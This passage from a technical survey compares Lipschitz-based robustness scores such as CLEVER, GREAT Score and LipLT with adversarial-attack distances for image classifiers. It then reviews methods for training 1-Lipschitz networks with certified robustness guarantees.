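| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.62 | 2 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.74 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.46 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.87 | 1 |
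| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.37 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.28 | 4 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The four MNIST networks form six pairs. The rankings agree on four and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. On CIFAR-10 they disagree on only one pair, and tau is 0.67.

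These disagreements fit the condition. On CIFAR-10, the score ranges from 28% to 87% of the attack distance, a factor of about 3. The attack distances differ by a factor of only 1.8, so the variation in looseness is large enough to reverse the order of any two models.

One of the misordered MNIST pairs affects a conclusion in the paper. Adding bounded ReLUs to the convolutional network raised its average CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833, and Weng and colleagues took such increases as a sign that a defence had made a network more resilient. But the average CW distance fell from 1.500 to 1.337, with a drop for each of the three types of targeted attack, so by this measure the defence did not help.

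For targeted changes on MNIST, tau is −0.33 for random and runner-up targets and 0 for the least likely class. In all three cases, the bounded-ReLU network ranks first by CLEVER score but third or last by attack distance. Its average CLEVER scores exceed the attack distances, so overestimation by CLEVER is at least part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, the two rankings agree completely for random targets and differ on one pair of networks for each of the other two target types.

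The results for the three ImageNet networks also depend on the target class.

| Target class | Order by CW distance | Order by CLEVER score | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ResNet-50, MobileNet, Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, MobileNet, ResNet-50 | 3 of 3 |
| Least likely | MobileNet, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | MobileNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 | 1 of 3 |
| Runner-up | Inception-v3, ResNet-50, MobileNet | Inception-v3, MobileNet, ResNet-50 | 1 of 3 |

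The scores completely reverse the ranking for random targets, but the three networks differ little in robustness. Their attack distances are 0.647, 0.603 and 0.595, so the most robust network is only 9% ahead of the least robust. The scores range from 46% to 78% of those distances, and this variation is more than enough to reverse such small differences.

The attack's own ranking also reverses completely when the target changes from the runner-up class to the least likely class. So even someone who trusts the attack completely has to say what kind of change they are worried about when asking which of these networks is most robust.

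These comparisons include too few networks to establish how well CLEVER ranks models in general. A random order of four models has a 3/8 chance of reaching a tau of at least 0.33 and a 1/6 chance of reaching at least 0.67. A random order of three models has a 1/6 chance of being completely reversed. The tables also give averages without error bars, so we can't tell whether a difference such as 1.548 against 1.500 would persist in a new sample of images.

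The attack distances may also be wrong. For the distilled CIFAR-10 network and the least likely class, the CW attack needed an average l2 change of 2.065, while I-FGSM, which the paper uses mainly for l-infinity changes, needed 1.540. So CW overestimated this average by at least a third, and a better attack might lower other values in the tables by different amounts. When CLEVER and an attack rank two models differently, that alone doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

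### What makes the looseness uneven

Differences in depth are probably the most common cause of wrong rankings. Fast-Lip's l-infinity bounds on Weng and colleagues' larger MNIST networks loosened so much with depth that a four-layer network would need an attack distance more than nine times that of a two-layer network to get the same score. Fast-Lip would compare the six- and seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks more fairly, because both bounds are extremely loose, but by about the same factor.

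Width has a smaller effect. Architectures can also differ in features that a particular method handles badly, such as skip connections. Two networks that compute the same function can have different norm products if their weights are scaled differently.

Training can make a Lipschitz bound looser or tighter. An adversarially trained network may be robust in a way that the bound can't capture, and would then rank too low. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, however, adversarial training seems to have tightened Fast-Lip's bounds, which would exaggerate the adversarially trained networks' lead without changing the order. The ranking can also depend on which bound is used. On MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko's global bound would rank the cross-Lipschitz network below the unregularized one unless the cross-Lipschitz network's local guarantee was more than 3.3 times the unregularized network's.

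Capping the score at the radius R can hide differences between models. Weng and colleagues' slope-based estimates for random targets on MNIST all exceeded the cap of 5, so the four networks got the same score. The cap can also reverse the order of models ranked by average score. Suppose two images have true distances of 0.3 and 10 for model A, and 0.4 and 0.6 for model B. A has the larger average distance. But if every bound equals the true distance, capped at 0.5, A's average score is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.40, which is lower than B's (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45.

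Scores in different norms can rank models differently even when every score is exact. Take two linear classifiers that both have a margin of 2, one with the gradient (3, 4) and the other with the gradient (0, 5.5). In the ℓ2 norm, their distances to the decision boundary are 2/5 = 0.40 and 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36, so the first classifier ranks higher. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distances are 2/7 ≈ 0.29 and 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36, so the second ranks higher.

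| Gradient of the margin | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| (0, 5.5) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The first classifier is more robust to l2 changes and the second to l-infinity changes. A ranking in one norm does not guarantee the same ranking in the other.

Pixel range and image size cause a similar problem. If a classifier's pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all its distances are 255 times as large. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared ImageNet models with different input sizes and divided l2 distances by the number of pixels to make the comparison fair. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the l2 norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so dividing by that square root would give equal scores to models that tolerate the same change per pixel. If one such model takes 224 × 224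 images and another takes 128 × 128 images, the raw l2 distance is 1.75 times as large for the first, while dividing by the number of pixels makes the score 1.75 times as large for the second.

A few inputs can dominate an average. If nine images have a distance of 0.1 for model A and the tenth has a distance of 5, the average is 0.59. Model B, with a distance of 0.5 for every image, has a lower average but is more robust on nine images out of ten. B ranks first by the median, or by the share of images above a radius between 0.1 and 0.5.

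*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two averages over CIFAR-10 images that rank two models in opposite orders. Both use the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast a model's predicted probabilities change around an input. A smaller eigenvalue suggests more robustness. The average eigenvalue is 0.77 for a ResNet-18 and 0.61 for a vision transformer, so the transformer appears more robust. The average reciprocal of the eigenvalue, where higher is better, is 125 for the ResNet and 77 for the transformer, so the ResNet appears more robust. For a third model, VGG16, the average eigenvalue is 0.09, whose reciprocal is about 11, but the average reciprocal is 97,686. Images with eigenvalues extremely close to zero must account for nearly all of that average.

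The choice of images can also affect the ranking. Researchers usually skip images that a model misclassifies, so each model's average covers a slightly different set. A weak model that misclassifies the difficult images is judged only on easier ones. Su and colleagues repeated their attacks on the 327 images that all their models classified correctly and found the same trends.

### Comparisons across more models

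Testing whether Lipschitz-based scores usually rank models correctly requires a larger group of models. Studies of larger groups appear to be scarce, and the ones described here provide mostly indirect evidence.

Su and colleagues computed CLEVER scores and attack distances for 18 ImageNet models, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). They plotted both measures against accuracy, and both tended to fall as accuracy rose. They didn't report how well the two rankings agree, and they used only 100 images for CLEVER, compared with 1,000 for the attacks.

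Su and colleagues fitted a line to each measure, using six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. As accuracy rises from AlexNet's 57% to NASNet's 83%, the fitted CW distance falls to a quarter of its initial value or less, while the fitted CLEVER score falls only to about half. The score as a fraction of the attack distance therefore at least doubles. This uneven looseness makes the models look more alike than they are, but it doesn't reverse their order, because both lines fall steadily. The lines don't show whether the scores correctly order the other 12 models, or models with similar accuracy.

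A more direct comparison comes from Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*. They ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks. For each of 500 images made by a generative model, the GREAT Score is

```
√(π/2) × (probability of the correct class − highest probability of another class)
```

or zero if the classifier is wrong. A model's score is the average over the images. This has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, with a margin in probabilities divided by √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. But the constant is the same for every model, so any differences between models come from their margins.

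Li and colleagues also calibrated the score by adjusting a temperature, a number that makes the predicted probabilities more or less extreme. They chose the temperature that brought the ranking closest to the ranking by CW distance on the generated images. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from its published averages.

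| Ranking compared with the GREAT Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench accuracy | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack accuracy on the generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| CW distance on the generated images | 0.38 | 0.77 |

The published averages give 0.62 instead of 0.66 for the first entry, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain. On five ImageNet models, the correlation with RobustBench was 0.8.

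Given the condition, we would expect the low correlation with CW distances before calibration. The ratio of average score to average attack distance ranges from 0.09 to 0.44 across models, a factor of almost 5, while the distances differ by a factor of only 1.8. For example, Augustin_WRN has the highest score, 0.583, and an attack distance of 1.332. Rebuffi_70_ddpm has the largest attack distance, 1.943, but scores only 0.451. Its distance is 1.5 times as large as Augustin_WRN's, but its ratio is smaller by a factor of 1.9. After calibration, the ratios lie between 0.62 and 0.95, and the rankings agree much better.

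Calibration requires running an attack on every model, so the calibrated score is no longer independent of attacks. Calibration also used the same 17 models and generated images as the evaluation, so the correlation may be lower than 0.90 for models that weren't used to choose the temperature.

The GREAT Score can't be a certified lower bound for every classifier, although Li and colleagues describe it as one. Making the probabilities more extreme raises the score of each correctly classified image towards √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 without moving the decision boundary. An ordinary network with very confident predictions could score close to 1.25 even if small changes to an image alter its prediction. The CIFAR-10 convolutional network in the CLEVER paper, for example, had an average attack distance of 0.195. So the pairwise test can't use GREAT Scores. Even if the uncalibrated scores were guaranteed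 lower bounds, the test couldn't rank any of the 136 pairs of models, because the highest score, 0.583, is below the lowest average attack distance, 1.084.

Zhang and colleagues compared a local Lipschitz constant with attack success on four CIFAR-10 models. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Model | Lipschitz constant | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.47 | 55% | 95% |
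| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 23% | 89% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 39% | 97% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 14% | 56% |

A lower value in any column suggests a more robust model. The order by Lipschitz constant differs from the order by CW success in one of the six pairs and from the order by PGD success in two, so Kendall's tau is 0.67 and 0.33. The untargeted CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10 and MNIST gave the same values, and with only four models, these are just as uncertain. The constants also leave out the margin. A model with a constant of 0.5 and a margin of 2 has a larger guaranteed distance than one with a constant of 0.1 and a margin of 0.2.

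No score could match every attack-based ranking, because those rankings disagree with each other. AutoAttack's rankings of the 17 CIFAR-10 models on test images and on generated images correlate at only 0.73. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 10,000 images had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 50,000, but CLEVER studies often use only 100 images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, compared AutoAttack with another attack-based protocol and found a rank correlation of 0.64. The average robustness score of its models fell from 0.20 to 0.04 under AutoAttack, which meant that many places in the ranking depended on small differences between models with almost no robustness left.

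Papers also use the name CLEVER for different quantities, so readers need to check the definition before comparing published scores. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the CLEVER column gives the length of a gradient, without the margin, so lower values mean more robustness. Treating those values as ordinary CLEVER scores, where higher means more robust, would reverse the ranking. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses the name for the average distance between samples of the same class. That distance involves neither a margin nor a gradient, so two classifiers evaluated on the same samples would get the same score even if their decision boundaries differ.

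## Can a network be trained so that the bound is close to the distance?

Most of the networks measured so far were trained without regard to their guaranteed bounds. Researchers can instead design a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant and train it to have large guaranteed distances. They usually choose a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does.

Knowing the Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself make the lower bound large. If all the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network are divided by 1,000, the network is still 1-Lipschitz and its boundary doesn't move, but the bound obtained by dividing the margin by the known constant of 1 becomes 1,000 times smaller. Training must therefore also keep the margins large.

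Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network guarantees an l2 distance of about 0.24 for the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34.

### Keeping each layer's constant at 1

For the l2 norm, many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I (the identity matrix). These matrices preserve length because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². If every weight matrix is orthogonal and every activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the norm product is 1.

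An ordinary training step breaks this property. For example, changing one off-diagonal entry of a 2 × 2 identity matrix from 0 to −0.1 raises its norm from 1 to 1.05. Ten layers with that norm have a norm product of 1.63.

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues introduced one remedy, a penalty on the entries of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Four such steps raise a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But the classification loss also keeps changing the weights, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, and the user still has to bound their norms.

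A second approach, parameterization, trains a matrix θ of unrestricted numbers and converts it into an orthogonal matrix. One such conversion is the Cayley transform:

```
A = θ − θᵀ
W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
```

For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, let θ be zero except for 0.5 in its top right corner. Then

```
A = |  0    0.5 |        W = | 0.6  −0.8 |
    | −0.5  0   |            | 0.8   0.6 |
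```

An input change of (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Training can give θ any value without affecting this preservation of length. Luo and colleagues point out that the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn. The matrix exponential of A, a related formula, can produce the half-turn.

The third approach changes the optimiser to stay within the set of orthogonal matrices. In the example with the identity matrix, the optimiser removes the part of the step that would leave the set and follows the set's curve, which rotates the matrix by 0.05 radians and keeps its norm at 1. LipNeXt, a 2026 design by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson for networks with up to billions of parameters, uses this approach. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolutional filters. LipNeXt instead multiplies the features at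 each position by an orthogonal matrix R, moves values between positions with a fixed shift, and multiplies by Rᵀ, all of which preserve length.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network guarantees an l2 radius ε if its margin exceeds √2 · ε. A common radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255 ≈ 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.20. The hinge loss charges each training image for any shortfall:

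```
max(0, 0.20 − (correct class's score − highest other score))
```

An image with a margin of 0.05 in favour of the correct class adds 0.15 to the loss, and one with a margin above 0.20 adds nothing.

Another option is to modify cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Subtracting 0.20 from the correct class's score before computing the loss turns a margin of 0.20 into a tie, so training keeps increasing the margin. A temperature setting smooths the loss. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified robust accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy more.

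GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. If the extra class has the highest score, the network has no certificate for that image at radius ε. Training the network to score the correct class above the extra one therefore raises certified robust accuracy. BRONet (2025) uses a loss that puts less weight on images whose margins are already large.

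### Signed distance classifiers

These losses enlarge the guaranteed distance but don't make it equal to the true one. With two classes, the ideal score is the signed distance from the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are meant to output this distance. If the score is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout a region around the boundary, the score equals the signed distance near the boundary, so the guaranteed bound is exact there.

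The score has to be smooth for the bound to be close to the distance. In Leino's corner example, the gradient has length 1 wherever it exists, but the bound is still loose near the corner.

The activation function also affects how close the bound is to the distance. During backpropagation, a ReLU that is off sets an entry of the gradient to zero, so (0.6, 0.8) may become (0.6, 0), and its length falls from 1 to 0.6. GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values, only reorders the entries and so preserves the length. Leino's experiments use the version for pairs, MinMax, which other papers call MaxMin. But GroupSort networks are piecewise linear, so they can't give exact bounds around such a corner.

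Brau and colleagues present the theory of signed distance classifiers but don't measure how closely trained networks match it. Even a near match would give a nearly tight bound. Suppose a smooth 1-Lipschitz score has a gradient length of at least 0.9 everywhere between an input and the boundary. Moving in the direction of steepest descent then lowers the score by at least 0.9 per unit of distance, so a score of 0.9 reaches zero on a path no longer than 1. The true distance is at most 1 and the bound is 0.9, so the tightness ratio is at least 0.9.

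### Training with a tighter bound

Some researchers leave the Lipschitz constant unconstrained and train the network with a tighter estimate of it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this with a local norm product in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021). If a ReLU stays off throughout the ball around an image, they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after it. They then multiply the norms of the smaller matrices.

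In the earlier three-ReLU example, ReLU C is always off in the ball of radius 0.5. Removing it lowers the l-infinity norm product from 14 to 6, which raises the guaranteed distance from 0.14 to 0.33, still below the true distance of 0.5.

Huang and colleagues also cap each ReLU's output at a level that the network learns. A ReLU that stays above its cap has a constant output, so it can also be left out of the calculation. The training adds a penalty to make ReLUs more likely to stay either off or above their caps.

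The local bound was most useful during training. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with a global bound, certified robust accuracy rose from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training the same architecture with the local bound gave 54.3%.

The bound used in training also has to be accurate. Huang and colleagues compute matrix norms by power iteration. With only two iterations from a random start at each training step, the final network had a certified robust accuracy of 0.5%, although it classified 69.0% of images correctly under attack. Ten iterations raised the certified accuracy to 51.6%.

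Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, used a tighter global bound called LipLT. It splits each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder:

```
ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2
```

For the earlier function g(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), the linear parts combine to (3x − x)/2 = x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The remainder's constant is at most half the norm product, or 4.47/2 ≈ 2.24. LipLT adds these to get 3.24, compared with 4.47 for the norm product and a true constant of 2. LipLT's bound is smaller than the norm product because the linear parts partly cancel before the norms are taken.

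One training method adds a penalty to the loss that falls as an image's guaranteed distance rises. The penalty uses a separate cross-Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. For the method's MNIST network, these constants averaged 64 over all pairs when computed with LipLT and 266 with the norm product. Using the norm product to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector, then multiplying by √2, gave 2,760.

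Fazlyab and colleagues certified barely 1% of the MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58 with norm products, and 63% with LipLT on the same network. But a GloRo network of the same architecture reached 50% with the norm product, because its training had kept that product small. So how loose a bound is depends partly on whether the network was trained with it.

### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

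Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, start from an adversarially trained network and replace some of its ReLUs with straight lines. A verifier has to allow for both states of a ReLU that may switch, but it can treat a line exactly. The method chooses ReLUs that switch often and could affect the next layer most, because their input ranges are wide and their outgoing weights are large, and then continues adversarial training.

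Han and Kim state that such a replacement never raises the true local constant if the line's slope is at most 1. The function g is a counterexample, because replacing ReLU(x) with x/2 changes its slopes around zero from 0 and 2 to −0.5 and 2.5, which raises the constant from 2 to 2.5. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, the l-infinity local Lipschitz constant fell from 65.95 to 16.63. Replacing the ReLUs with the lowest scores instead gave 17.49, so the choice of ReLUs had little effect. The verified accuracies were 52.0% and 51.7%, a difference of three images in 1,000.

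### Can the plain norm product be enough?

Kuang and colleagues argue that training can make the norm product a tight bound on the Lipschitz constant if the network has enough spare parameters. In the earlier example, two layers cancel out but have a norm product of 10. A penalty on the product can turn both layers into the identity without changing the output.

They also replace ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos x and sin x. The slopes, −sin x and cos x, form a vector of length 1 for every x, so no unit can go dead. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because a combination of a sine and a cosine can represent any shifted sine wave. During training, the weight on the norm-product penalty rises when the product is above its target and falls when it is below.

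Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. The table shows the training cross-entropy for three of them. Sandwich and convex potential layers are more elaborate and guarantee the limit by design.

| Limit on the constant | Sandwich | Convex potential layers | ReLU with norm product | Cosine and sine with norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
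| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine-and-sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three tightest. At the limit of 100, even the ReLU network trained with the norm product had a lower loss than Sandwich. At the limit of 10, the ReLU network's loss was about 11 times that of convex potential layers, so the new activation function matters most when the limit is tight.

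A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a much larger guaranteed distance. Cross-entropy falls roughly exponentially as the margin grows, so dividing the loss by 2.5 adds only about ln 2.5 ≈ 0.9 to the margin. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, that adds about 0.006 to the guaranteed distance. If every image had the average loss and one close rival class, the guaranteed distance would be about 0.57 for the best network at the limit of 10, and only 0.13 for the best at 100. The tightest limits, where the elaborate layers did best, are therefore probably the most important for robustness. Kuang and colleagues report test accuracies between 98.05% and 98.79% for all the methods, but their main results don't include certified robust accuracy.

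### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy at a given radius lies between its certified robust accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The following l2 results come from Huang and colleagues and from Fazlyab and colleagues, who used PGD as the attack. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
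|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | GloRo, MaxMin | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Local bound, MaxMin | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LipLT | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Local bound | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | LipLT | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
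| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | Local bound, MaxMin | 36.9% | 33.3% | 23.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | LipLT | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

For the LipLT network on CIFAR-10, the last two columns differ by 8 percentage points, so at most 11% of the images it classifies robustly at this radius lack a certificate. On MNIST, the columns differ by 25 points, and at most 28% of such images lack one. The true shares may be smaller because PGD can miss adversarial examples.

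The gap includes only the images whose bound is below the chosen radius and whose true distance may be above it, so a small gap doesn't prove that the bounds are close to the true distances. For example, an image with a true distance of 1 and a guaranteed bound of 0.2 is certified at a radius of 0.141, so it isn't part of the gap, even though its tightness ratio is only 0.2.

Han and Kim report l-infinity results for a small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. They measure verified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. MTL-IBP and CTBench train networks with other kinds of guaranteed bound.

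| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial, with grafted lines | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 71.5% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| CTBench | 71.0% | 61.1% | 58.3% |

Grafting reduced the gap from 26 points to 4. About 30% of that reduction came from lower accuracy under attack, so the network became easier to certify but probably also less robust. The gap doesn't show how loose the Lipschitz bound is, because these verified accuracies come from a branch-and-bound verifier, which can certify images that the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant cannot.

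The l2 results date from 2021 and 2023 and are probably no longer the best. Brau and colleagues report that adding images from generative models to the training data has since raised certified robust accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. BRONet and LipNeXt also benefited from such images. But each additional image helps less. In a 2025 study of CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set added about 5 points.

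### The cost of a guarantee

These methods often reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the LipLT network is almost 13 points less accurate than the ordinary network. On MNIST, the gap is less than 3 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the LipLT network is 12 points less accurate, but the network trained with local bounds is slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

A classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant and still be accurate, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. The loss of accuracy must come from something else, such as the demand for large margins, restrictions on the layers, or difficulties in training. Brau and colleagues also cite proofs that some 1-Lipschitz designs, including residual networks with ReLUs, can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, but these proofs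 don't show that training will find a good approximation.

In return, a network with a known global constant gives a prediction and a guaranteed distance in one forward pass. Verifiers run a separate, often slow computation for each input. Randomized smoothing, another certification method, classifies many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Some designs require more computation than an ordinary forward pass. Certain convolutional layers need a Fourier transform and its inverse for every prediction. The local bounds of Huang and colleagues require a new norm calculation for each image, but this was necessary for only 13.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, either the global bound was enough or an attack on the network succeeded.

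The guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. Gram iteration bounds each norm from above, which avoids the underestimates of power iteration. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.
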